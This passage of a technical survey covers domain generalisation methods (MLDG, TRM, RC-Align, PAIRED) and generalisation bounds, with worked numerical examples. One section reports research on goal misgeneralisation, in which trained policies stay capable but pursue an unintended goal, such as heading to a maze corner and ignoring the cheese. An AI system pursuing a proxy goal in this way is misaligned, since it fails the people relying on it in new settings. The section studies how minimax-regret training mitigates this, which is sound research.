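We can calculate the effect of the third term in a variant of Arjovsky's example. As before, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ is $\beta_eY$ plus noise, but now $\beta_e$ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The model predicts $aX_1+bX_2$, so its parameters are $a$ and $b$. Its squared errors in the two environments are

$$F=2+a^2+3b^2-2a-4b+2ab,\qquad G=2+a^2+b^2-2a.$$

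The best weights $(a,b)$ are $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ in the first environment and $(1,\ 0)$ in the second.

Suppose training starts at $(0,0)$, where both errors are 2. The gradients are $(-2,-4)$ and $(-2,0)$, so increasing $a$ slightly would reduce the error in both environments, but increasing $b$ would reduce it only in the first. Their dot product is 4. A virtual step on the first environment with $\alpha=0.1$ leads to $(0.2,\ 0.4)$, where $F$ has fallen to 0.68 and $G$ to 1.80. The first-order formula predicts $2-0.1\times4=1.60$ for $G$. Most of the 0.20 difference comes from the increase in $b$, which adds 0.16 to $G$.

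Pooled training ends at $(0.857,\ 0.286)$. The two environments' gradients there are $(0.29,-0.57)$ and $(-0.29,\ 0.57)$, exact opposites, so any small step that helps in one environment hurts in the other. If each environment serves as the test part half the time and $\lambda=1$, MLDG ends at $(0.882,\ 0.308)$, which gives slightly more weight to the unstable feature $X_2$ than pooled training does. In a new environment with $\beta_e=-1$, MLDG's squared error is 1.99, compared with 1.92 for pooled training and 1 for a model that uses only $X_1$.

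This happens because $X_2$ has three times as much variance in the first environment as in the second, so the gradient for $b$ changes three times as fast there. A slightly larger $b$ therefore shrinks the first gradient more than it enlarges the second, and the two conflict less. If we rescale $X_2$ to a variance of 1 in each environment, the effect reverses, and $b$ is 0.315 with pooled training and 0.303 with MLDG. The change is small in both versions. Agreement between gradients thus depends on the scale of the inputs as well as on which features are stable.

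The same calculation reveals a connection with IRM. For any two gradients,

$$-\nabla F\cdot\nabla G=\tfrac12\Big(\|\nabla F\|^2+\|\nabla G\|^2-\|\nabla F+\nabla G\|^2\Big).$$

At a minimum of the pooled loss with two environments, the gradients sum to zero and the last term disappears. With $\lambda=1$, MLDG's extra term is then $\alpha$ times the squared length of either gradient. The commonly used version of IRM also penalises squared gradient length, but only for the gradient with respect to the predictor $w$.

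### Going through the environments in sequence

*Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extends MLDG. Each training step puts all the environments in a random order instead of using one split. It computes the loss on the first environment, takes a virtual step from $\theta$, and computes the loss on the second at the resulting parameters. It then takes a new virtual step from $\theta$, this time using the sum of the losses so far, and computes the loss on the third environment at the resulting parameters. It repeats this for each remaining environment.

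There are $N!$ ways to order $N$ environments, 24 for four environments, whereas MLDG has only $N$ ways to leave one out. But the additional variety may be smaller than the difference in these counts, because with $\lambda=1$ every order has the same first-order expansion, which is the sum of all the losses minus $\alpha$ times the dot products for all pairs of environments (six pairs for four environments). The order affects only terms of size $\alpha^2$ and smaller.

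A faster version does without virtual tests. It takes one ordinary gradient step on each environment in turn, in random order, and then moves $\theta$ a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from its starting point to the end point. To see why this also favours agreement, take two environments with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and matrices of second derivatives $H_1$ and $H_2$ at the starting point. If the first step uses environment 1, the gradient for the second step is approximately $g_2-\alpha H_2g_1$. Averaging the sum of the two steps' gradients over both orders gives

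$$g_1+g_2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(H_2g_1+H_1g_2\big)=g_1+g_2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The last term moves the parameters towards a larger dot product. With $\gamma=1$, the method is gradient descent on one environment at a time, so ordinary training with suitably arranged minibatches has some of this effect.

The fast version of the sequential method also removes almost all the extra training time. Li and colleagues trained an image network for 3,000 steps, which took 11.0 minutes with pooled training, 49.8 with MLDG, 72.6 with the full sequential method and 11.0 with its fast version. The fast version was about as accurate as the full one.

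### Training on one environment and testing on the worst of the others

Transfer risk minimisation (TRM), the method of Xu and Jaakkola, goes back to separate predictors on shared features. RGM uses the predictor $w_e$, trained on environment $e$ alone, as an oracle for that environment. TRM tests the same predictor in the other environments. The transfer risk of a representation is

$$\mathcal{T}(\phi)=\sum_e\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{k\neq e}p_k\,L^k(w_e\circ\phi),\qquad w_e\in\arg\min_w L^e(w\circ\phi),$$

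where the weights $p_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. They define a mixture of the other environments, and the maximum is over all such mixtures. Since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest element, the worst mixture is always a single environment.

In the earlier example, the environments have means of 0, 1 and 5, the model predicts a constant, and outcomes do not vary within an environment. The predictor from the first environment has a loss of 1 in the second and 25 in the third, so it contributes the larger loss, 25, to the transfer risk. The other two predictors contribute 16 and 25, for a total of 66. The held-out regrets total only 31.5, because RGM's left-out predictors each train on two environments.

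Now suppose outcomes in the environment with mean 1 have a variance of 30. The predictors from the other two environments would then have losses of 31 and 46 there, making it the worst environment for both, although its mean is the closest to theirs. Regret would not change. Xu and Jaakkola suggest a version that adds up the losses instead of taking the maximum, and expect it to be less sensitive to outlying environments.

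In practice they shift weight gradually towards the environments with higher losses, which made training more stable than switching abruptly to the worst one. They multiply each weight by $e^{\eta L^k}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $L^k$ is the loss on environment $k$, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two environments start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.5, then with $\eta=1$ the weights become 0.43 and 0.57.

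### The gradient through the predictor

Unlike RGM, TRM takes into account that changing the features also changes the best predictor on them. Let $P$ be the worst mixture for $e$, and let $H_e$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $L^e$ with respect to $w$. Xu and Jaakkola show that the full gradient with respect to $\phi$ is the gradient of

$$\underbrace{L^P(w_e\circ\phi)}_{\text{direct transfer}}\ -\ \underbrace{v^\top\nabla_wL^e(w_e\circ\phi)}_{\text{weighted gradient matching}},\qquad v=H_e^{-1}\nabla_wL^P(w_e\circ\phi),$$

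with $w_e$ and $v$ treated as constants. The direct term measures how well the current predictor transfers. The matching term is a dot product between the predictor's gradients in $e$ and in $P$, weighted by the inverse of $H_e$. Its value is zero, because $w_e$ is optimal in $e$, but it still affects training because its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is generally not zero.

An example in which each part is a single number shows what the correction does. Let the losses be $(w\phi-2)^2$ in $e$ and $(w\phi-1)^2$ in $P$, and let $\phi=1$, so training on $e$ gives $w_e=2$. If $w_e$ stays fixed, the loss in $P$ changes at a rate of 4 as $\phi$ increases, so gradient descent would reduce $\phi$. But retraining on $e$ after that would raise $w_e$ until $w_e\phi$ was 2 again, and the loss in $P$ would still be 1. The matching term contributes $-4$, which makes the full gradient zero, as it should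 be.

Calculating $H_e^{-1}$ for a real predictor takes a lot of compute, so Xu and Jaakkola approximate its product with a vector by the first terms of a series. They acknowledge that the result can be very noisy with small minibatches. They also multiply the matching term by a tunable weight between 0.001 and 1, although only a weight of 1 gives the exact gradient. Leaving the term out reduced accuracy only slightly on two image datasets. Like RGM, the full method adds the ordinary loss of a main predictor.

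### Does transfer risk avoid IRM's failure?

Xu and Jaakkola prove that some classifiers satisfy the commonly used version of IRM almost perfectly but have a high transfer risk. Their theorem concerns data with two labels, stable features whose average for each label is the same in every environment, and many unstable features whose averages differ between environments. They construct a feature extractor that hides an input's unstable features if the input is near the centre of any training environment but one.

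When there are many unstable features, nearly all the examples from an environment lie within a fixed distance of its centres. The extractor therefore hides the unstable features of almost every training example outside the one exposed environment. A predictor that is optimal in the exposed environment is also very nearly optimal in the others, so IRM's penalty is close to zero. But in a test environment far from all the training environments, the extractor hides almost nothing, so the classifier relies on unstable features just as an ERM classifier would.

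Transfer risk exposes the problem in one training environment when the unstable features in another point in a sufficiently opposite direction. A predictor trained in the second environment has weights that suit the unstable features there, so its expected loss in the first is at least about 0.69, the loss from assigning both labels equal probability.

But this proof depends on the extractor not hiding the unstable features near one training environment's centres. If it hid them there too, predictors from every training environment would agree on almost all the training data. The transfer risk would then also be low, and the classifier would still fail in the distant test environment. A flexible enough feature extractor can therefore make TRM fail, just as it can RGM.

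A second result covers a linear extractor with one stable and one unstable feature. If the unstable feature's averages cancel across the training environments, the summed version of transfer risk is lowest when the extractor keeps only the stable feature. The proof relies on the convexity of the logistic loss. By the same reasoning, pooled training of a linear classifier would also ignore the unstable feature, so the result gives no reason to prefer TRM to ERM in that setting.

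### Each environment as a query against the rest

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses the virtual step again. Its method, RC-Align, is for environments that differ both in how common each class is and in what its examples look like. One environment serves as the query and the others as the support. A bound on the query's risk in terms of the support motivates the objective, and the next section discusses that bound.

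The virtual step minimises two losses on the support environments, the first of which is the usual classification loss. The second measures the distance from each example's features to the average features of every class in the other support environments. It converts these distances into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. For example, if there are two classes and the distance is 1 to the correct class's average and 3 to the other's, the correct class has probability $1/(1+e^{-2})=0.88$. Minimising this loss brings the features of same-class examples from different environments closer together.

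After the virtual step, RC-Align computes the classification loss on the query environment and uses its gradient to update the original parameters. MLDG's update also includes the loss on the environments used for the virtual step. RC-Align ignores second derivatives to save time. During the virtual step, it trains on blends of different examples' internal features, a technique called manifold mixup.

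An ablation on four collections of photographs separates these components.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| MLDG | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| ERM with the alignment loss | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Alignment loss and held-out query | 80.2% | 67.4% |
| The same with manifold mixup | 81.0% | 68.5% |

The alignment loss accounts for 2.1 of the 3.5 points of improvement in average accuracy. Adding the held-out query to that loss gives only another 0.6 points, so the result supports matching classes across environments more than it supports holding environments out.

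### How the methods differ from a penalty on held-out regret

The next table sets these methods beside the regret penalty of Jin and colleagues. Times are multiples of pooled training.

| Method | What trains on what | Tested on | Average or worst case | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGM | One predictor on all environments but $e$, an oracle on $e$ | $e$ | Sum of regrets | One backward pass; two small extra predictors per environment |
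| MLDG | The whole model, for one virtual step, on some environments | The other environments | Average loss | Second derivatives; 1.2 to 4.5 times |
| Sequential MLDG | The whole model, for one virtual step, on the environments so far | The next one in the sequence | Sum of losses | 6.6 times; fast version 1.0 |
| TRM | One predictor on $e$ | The worst of the others | Worst loss for each $e$, then summed | Optimal predictor and approximate inverse; 1.5 times |
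| RC-Align | The whole model, for one virtual step, on all environments but $e$ | $e$ | Average loss | No second derivatives; 1.45 times |

The times come from different datasets, computers and implementations, so they do not give a reliable ranking. For MLDG alone, Yeom and colleagues measured 1.16 times the running time of pooled training, Xu and Jaakkola 1.8 times and Li and colleagues 4.5 times.

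The methods also differ in how completely they hold an environment out. RGM's left-out predictor never trains on $e$, but its feature extractor does. In MLDG and RC-Align, the virtual step excludes the test environment but starts from parameters that earlier steps fitted to it. None of the losses in the table therefore estimates performance in an unseen environment. Estimating that still requires the outer loop described in the first section.

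### Generating environments in reinforcement learning

One can also hold out environments in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn as much total reward, or return, as possible. Li and colleagues applied MLDG to the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with nine pole lengths as environments. They trained on six lengths, using four for each virtual step and two to test it. At the three unseen lengths, MLDG's average return was 165 out of a possible 200, compared with 97 for pooled training.

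With a simulator, one can also generate new environments and search for those in which the policy has high regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced such a method, PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. It trains three neural networks:

- a designer, which builds an environment, for example by placing walls, a goal and a starting point on a grid;
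- a protagonist, the policy that the developers want to use;
- an antagonist, a second policy that acts in the same environment.

The regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The designer and the antagonist learn to increase it, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The antagonist therefore has the same role as RGM's oracle predictor. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues calculate the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return over several attempts.

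Maximising regret avoids the problems with the two obvious alternatives. Placing walls at random, known as domain randomisation, rarely produces anything like a maze. A designer that only minimises the protagonist's return can wall off the goal, leaving the protagonist nothing to learn. An impossible maze has zero regret because both policies fail, and an easy maze has little because both succeed. Regret is highest in mazes that only the antagonist solves. If faster solutions earn more reward, the easiest of these mazes have the most regret, so the difficulty tends to rise gradually as the protagonist improves.

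Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist together respond optimally to the protagonist. They note that training with several agents may never reach such an equilibrium. They tested the policies in two difficult mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

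| Training method | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 0% | 0% |
| Designer minimises return | 10% | 0% |
| Designer maximises regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

### Regret against goal misgeneralisation

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use regret for a different purpose in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy remains capable in new environments but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a policy that always goes to the corner does almost as well as one that goes to the cheese.

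Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 10,000 training mazes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.0001 below the optimum, so training that stops within 0.0001 of the optimum could produce it. But in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, its regret could be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that approximately maximising average return permits goal misgeneralisation when such mazes are rare enough.

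They also prove that approximately minimising worst-case regret does not. When the policy can observe the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and therefore on average over any mixture of them. This guarantee holds only if the deployment mazes are among those the designer can choose and the reward is correct even in the rare ones.

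Their experiments used three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the policy could learn to seek the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes mostly had three keys and ten chests, but test mazes had ten keys and three chests, so a policy that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the two goals, from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and tested only on mazes that distinguished them.

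They compared random sampling with two methods that search for mazes with high regret. Prioritised level replay stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored mazes. Each method took the best attainable return in a maze to be either the highest return that training had achieved there so far or the exact maximum, which an algorithm calculated from the maze's layout.

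With random sampling, policies pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods were robust when these mazes made up 1 per cent of training. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, including 0.001 per cent.

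The estimate of the best return was crucial in the key task. When there are few chests, a policy seldom achieves a high return by chance, so the highest return so far can be far below the true maximum. The estimated regret is then too low in exactly the mazes that are needed for training. When ACCEL used the highest return so far as its estimate, it did worse than random sampling. An overfitted oracle in RGM has the opposite effect, making the estimated regret too high.

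Regret-based methods can only store mazes they encounter. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, so goal misgeneralisation still occurred when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing mazes in that distribution.

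## What do the theoretical bounds guarantee?

Generalisation bounds are theorems that put an upper limit on how far a model's risk in unseen environments can exceed a measurable quantity. Some assume that environments are drawn at random, and these are useful only when there are many environments. Others don't assume this, but they cover only new environments that resemble combinations of the old ones.

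### One fixed predictor

Take a predictor $f$ trained on other data, a loss between 0 and 1, and $N$ independent draws from the environment distribution $Q$. Let $R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]$ be the true average risk and $\hat R(f)$ the average of the $N$ observed losses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

$$P\left(\big|\hat R(f)-R(f)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)\ge 1-\delta.$$

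At $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.78 with three environments and 0.14 with 100. If a model's average error at three hospitals is 0.13, we can only rule out a true average error above 0.91. Reducing the margin to 0.05 requires 738 hospitals.

The number of examples in each environment does not appear in the formula, because the observed loss at a random hospital lies between 0 and 1 and its mean equals the average true loss across hospitals, whether it is computed from 10 patches or 10,000.

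With three environments, a tighter inequality than Hoeffding's would hardly help. Suppose a model is always wrong at 70 per cent of hospitals and always right at the rest. It would score perfectly at three randomly chosen hospitals with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7 per cent, so three perfect scores can't rule out an average error of 0.70 with 97.5 per cent confidence. With more environments, Hoeffding's inequality can be looser than necessary. A hundred perfect scores rule out an average error above 0.036 at the same confidence, well below the 0.14 margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives.

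### What learning the predictor adds

If the same environments also help choose the predictor, the margin has to hold for all candidates at once. With $K$ candidates, it grows to $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(2N)}$. For 100 environments, that is 0.18 with 20 candidates and 0.30 with a million. For three environments and 20 candidates, it is 1.06, which is too large to rule out any possible value of the risk.

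Neural networks with adjustable weights form an infinite class, so we need another measure of its size. A common one is the Rademacher complexity. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ and $k$ examples, it is

$$\mathfrak{R}_k(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. This measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can follow random signs. It is 0 for a single predictor. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is 1/2 for a class that can get any chosen subset of the examples wrong and the rest right.

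Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use this measure to bound the average risk. With $N$ independent environments and $m$ examples in each, they prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+s(mN)+s(N),\qquad\text{where}\quad s(k)=2\mathfrak{R}_k(\mathcal{F})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

The term $s(mN)$ accounts for the limited number of examples, and $s(N)$ accounts for the limited number of environments. For three hospitals with 1,000 patches each and 95 per cent confidence, the square-root parts of these terms are 0.08 and 2.56. Collecting 100 times as many patches per hospital would reduce the 0.08 to 0.008 but leave the 2.56 unchanged. With fewer than 20 environments, the square-root part of $s(N)$ exceeds 1 even for a single fixed predictor.

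The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ depends on how freely the class can fit $N$ examples, one from each environment. A linear classifier with three weights can usually fit any labelling of three examples, and any image network is at least as flexible, so with three hospitals $2\mathfrak{R}_N$ is already 1.

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) lists the number of environments in common benchmarks. The next table applies the formulas to some of these counts at 95 per cent confidence, as if every environment in the dataset were available.

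| Dataset | Environments | Margin, fixed predictor | Margin, best of 20 | Square-root part of $s(N)$ in the bound by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in DomainBed | 3 | 0.78 | 1.06 | 2.56 |
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | 5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 1.99 |
| Largest in DomainBed | 6 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 323 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecular scaffolds) | 120,084 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

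Li and colleagues also show that the risk of ERM approaches that of the best model in the class at a rate of $1/\sqrt{mN}+1/\sqrt N$. They argue that anyone justifying a rival method in theory should prove a faster rate or show that its class of models can extrapolate to new environments. They also infer from the extra complexity term that a model for unseen environments should be simpler than one for new examples from known environments. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a larger upper bound on the error does not imply a larger error.

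### From the average to most environments

A low average can hide some very bad environments. Li and colleagues address this with Cantelli's inequality, by which the risk in a new environment is at most

$$R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\big]}$$

with probability at least $1-\kappa$. If a model's error averages 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals, it is at most 25 per cent at nine hospitals out of ten. This requires knowing the standard deviation. Given only the average of 10 per cent, the model might be wrong about every patient at a tenth of hospitals, and the bound rises to 100 per cent.

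Li and colleagues replace the unknown variance with a limit that depends on the average. Their worst-case bound then rises and falls with their average-case bound, so the same strength of regularisation minimises both. They therefore suggest that one strategy for choosing models should suit both goals. However, minimising both bounds does not guarantee that the same model minimises both errors. In the first section's table of hospitals, the model with the lowest average error did not have the lowest worst-case error.

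Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead bound the share of environments in which the error exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They assume that some predictor in the class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment, but they assume nothing about how the environments relate to one another. Their learner picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over the training environments.

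Dwork and colleagues prove that a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension determines the required number of environments up to logarithmic factors. It is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every way of dividing the set in two, some predictor has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in one part and above $\tau$ in every environment in the other. The dimension is small if predictors that do well in some environments also do well in the rest. It is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class of predictors can label in every possible way. It can also be far smaller.

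For a finite class of predictors, we can calculate how many training environments are needed. Suppose there are enough examples to know every error exactly. If a predictor's error exceeds $\tau$ in more than a share $\gamma$ of environments, the probability that it stays within $\tau$ in all $N$ training environments is below $(1-\gamma)^N$. To be 95 per cent confident that the chosen predictor's error exceeds $\tau$ in at most a tenth of environments, we need 29 training environments for one candidate, 57 for 20 candidates and 160 for a million. If one fixed predictor succeeds in three environments, we can conclude with the same confidence only that it meets the threshold in at least 37 per cent of environments.

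### Worst-case regret over reweighted data

Agarwal and Zhang prove a bound on regret that does not depend on the number of environments. They start with $n$ examples from one training distribution $P_0$, such as the pooled data from several hospitals. The bound covers a set of distributions $P$ that reweight $P_0$, making some kinds of example rarer and others more common, by a factor of at most $B$. Their analysis assumes the set is finite.

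Let $\hat f$ be the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret on the reweighted training data. For a bounded loss that changes smoothly with the prediction, with high probability

$$\sup_{P}\mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f)\ \le\ \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sup_{P}\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)+O\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the lowest worst-case regret any predictor in the class can achieve. In the paper's example with three models and two environments, it is 0.50, so more data cannot bring the guarantee below 0.50. The second term accounts for the error from using a finite sample. It omits constants and factors for the complexity of the model class and the number of distributions.

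For squared loss and a class that contains every weighted average of its members, the sampling term improves to $O(B/n)$, although the factor in front of the best achievable regret may then exceed 1. But Agarwal and Zhang construct a case that meets these conditions in which minimising worst-case risk approaches the optimal worst-case risk no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. If all the distributions are normal with the same mean but different variances, minimising regret guarantees a risk close to each distribution's own variance, whereas minimising worst-case risk guarantees only a risk close to the largest variance.

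To illustrate $B$, suppose a hospital supplies 100 of 10,000 pooled examples. A distribution of only its patients gives each of those examples a weight of 100. In the more detailed version of the bound, the main sampling term is the square root of the mean squared weight divided by $n$, which is $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$. This equals $1/\sqrt{100}$, the value for the hospital's 100 examples alone, so the other 9,900 examples don't reduce this term.

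In the basic method, a rare hospital like this one also weakens the guarantee for all the others. The rescaled variant divides each distribution's regret by a factor that grows with its weights, then minimises the largest result. If a single predictor is optimal in every distribution, each distribution's guarantee depends on its own weights. With squared loss, the sampling term is then of order $2/n$ for a hospital with half the data and $100/n$ for the rare hospital. If no predictor is optimal everywhere, the guaranteed regret itself grows in proportion to the weights, so the rare hospital's guarantee is 50 times as loose as that of the hospital with half the data.

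For a new hospital, the main limitation is the set of distributions the bound covers. In the earlier example, where a scanner adds 10 to a feature, the new values never occur at the other hospital. No reweighting can produce them, so the bound does not apply, whatever the value of $B$.

### Mixtures of the training environments

Freni and colleagues prove a non-probabilistic guarantee for worst-case regret. It covers every new environment whose joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is a mixture $P=\sum_k q_kP_k$ of the training distributions, with non-negative weights $q_k$ that add up to 1. For every predictor, the largest regret over all such mixtures equals the largest regret over the training environments, so a predictor that minimises the second also minimises the first.

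The reason is that risk in a mixture is the weighted average of the risks in its parts, while the lowest attainable risk is at least the weighted average of the lowest attainable risks. A single predictor for the mixture can't beat a separate optimal predictor for each part. Subtracting gives

$$R^P(f)-\min_gR^P(g)\ \le\ \sum_kq_k\Big[R^k(f)-\min_gR^k(g)\Big],$$

and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest element.

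The assumption holds for a hospital where 60 per cent of patients resemble those at hospital A and 40 per cent resemble those at hospital B. It does not hold for a hospital whose scanner produces images with a brightness halfway between those from A and B, because neither A nor B produces such images.

A further result covers some of these intermediate cases. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, and the average outcome for each input in the new environment is a weighted average of the training environments' averages, with the same weights for every input. If the class contains all such weighted averages, regret in the new environment again cannot exceed the largest training regret. Freni and colleagues note that this holds for regret even when the noise differs between environments, but may then fail for squared error.

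For the three environments with means 0, 1 and 5, the constant prediction with the lowest worst-case regret is 2.5, and its largest regret is 6.25. A new environment with a mean of 3 lies within the range of those means, and predicting 2.5 there has a regret of 0.25. If its outcomes have a variance of 100, the squared error is 100.25, but the regret is still 0.25. An environment with a mean of 8 lies outside the range, and its regret is 30.25.

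These results concern the true distributions. With real data, one also has to estimate the regret in each training environment, and these estimates have the errors described in the second section.

### Environments that arrive one after another

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski) studies a learner that can update its predictor each round. After the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses a mixture of a fixed set of environments. The learner's loss is the predictor's risk on that mixture, and the learner can use this loss to choose its next predictor. The goal is a small online regret, the learner's excess loss over the best single predictor in hindsight.

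For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, the adversary can provably force a regret of order $\log T$ after $T$ rounds. ERM on the environments seen so far achieves this rate, so it is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case regret by more than a constant factor.

The constant in the bounds can be large. Suppose the learner predicts the same value for every input, the loss is squared error, and two environments have means of 0 and 1. Under the theorems, the worst-case regret of ERM after 100 rounds is between 0.14 and 5.19, which is at most about 0.05 per round. After three rounds, the upper limit is 0.61 per round.

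The results change if the adversary can extrapolate by giving some environments slightly negative weights. Against an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round falls to zero. If the adversary must fix the sequence in advance, regret is at least of order $\sqrt T$. A noisy variant of ERM, which adds a random linear function of the parameters to the total loss before minimising it, matches that rate, but it has to solve difficult non-convex problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that guaranteeing vanishing regret per round is NP-hard even when the sequence is fixed in advance, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist.

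Online regret compares the learner with the best single predictor for all the environments, whereas predictive regret compares it with a separate oracle predictor for each environment. Suppose environments with means 0, 1 and 5 arrive in that order and the learner starts by predicting 0. ERM then predicts 0, 0 and 0.5, for a total loss of 21.25. The best single constant, 2, would have had a total loss of 14, so the online regret is 7.25. The three predictive regrets total 31.5.

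If environments with means of 0 and 5 alternate for a long time, ERM settles near 2.5 and its online regret per round approaches zero. Its regret against a locally trained predictor stays at about 6.25 in every round. A hospital deciding whether to train its own model therefore can't use the online result to work out how much it would gain. The result also assumes that the model keeps learning after deployment.

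### How many environments any method needs

A lower bound sets a limit that no method can beat. Suppose doctors at 55 per cent of hospitals label a certain kind of patch as tumour, and doctors at the rest label it as normal. The best single label is "tumour". Collecting more patches from one hospital gives information only about that hospital's convention. With three hospitals, the majority label is wrong 42.5 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 270 hospitals.

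If the split between hospitals can have any size, no method can guarantee an expected excess error below 0.087 with three hospitals or about 0.017 with 100. Excess error is the error above that of the best single answer.

Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a more general result for unlimited examples per environment. Let $V$ be the VC dimension of the class, and let $h$ measure how far the environments are from an even split, from 0 for a tie to 1 for unanimity. If $N\ge V$, there are environment distributions for which the expected excess error of every method is at least

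$$c\,\min\left(\frac{V-1}{Nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{V-1}{N}}\right)$$

for some constant $c>0$. When the split is nearly even, an excess error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $V/\varepsilon^2$ environments. The dependence on $V$ makes sense because an environment can consist entirely of one kind of example. In that case $N$ environments reveal only $N$ labels, as in ordinary learning from $N$ examples.

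Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the disappointing results on DomainBed to its small number of environments. The theorem does not directly apply there, since neural networks have a VC dimension $V$ far larger than the number of environments, which is at most six. But the bound extends to this case because a learner given $V$ environments can ignore some of them. The lowest guaranteed error with fewer than $V$ environments is therefore at least as high as with exactly $V$, where the bound is close to $c$. However, the value of $c$ is unspecified, and a worst-case theorem does not show that any particular dataset is hard.

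They also used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, to test the effect of having more environments. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy. The link between colour and label varies between training environments and is absent in the test environment. The table gives test accuracy for models chosen by validation on the training environments.

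| Training environments | ERM | IRM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

This setup favours adding environments because the researchers drew the link between colour and label uniformly from its whole range and tested at the midpoint. As environments accumulate, positive and negative links cancel in the pooled data, and even ERM learns to ignore colour. A test environment at one end of the range would have been harder.

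### Three bounds from 2026

Yeom and colleagues bound the risk in the query environment $i$ by the risk in the support, the mixture of the other environments, written $-i$. Let $\pi_i(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in the query, $\pi_{-i}(c)$ its share in the support, and $R_{-i,c}$ the model's risk on class $c$ in the support. The bound is

$$R_i\le R_{-i}+\sum_c\big|\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)\big|R_{-i,c}+L\sum_c\pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c}).$$

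Here $P_{i,c}$ is the distribution of the features of class $c$, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the features of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

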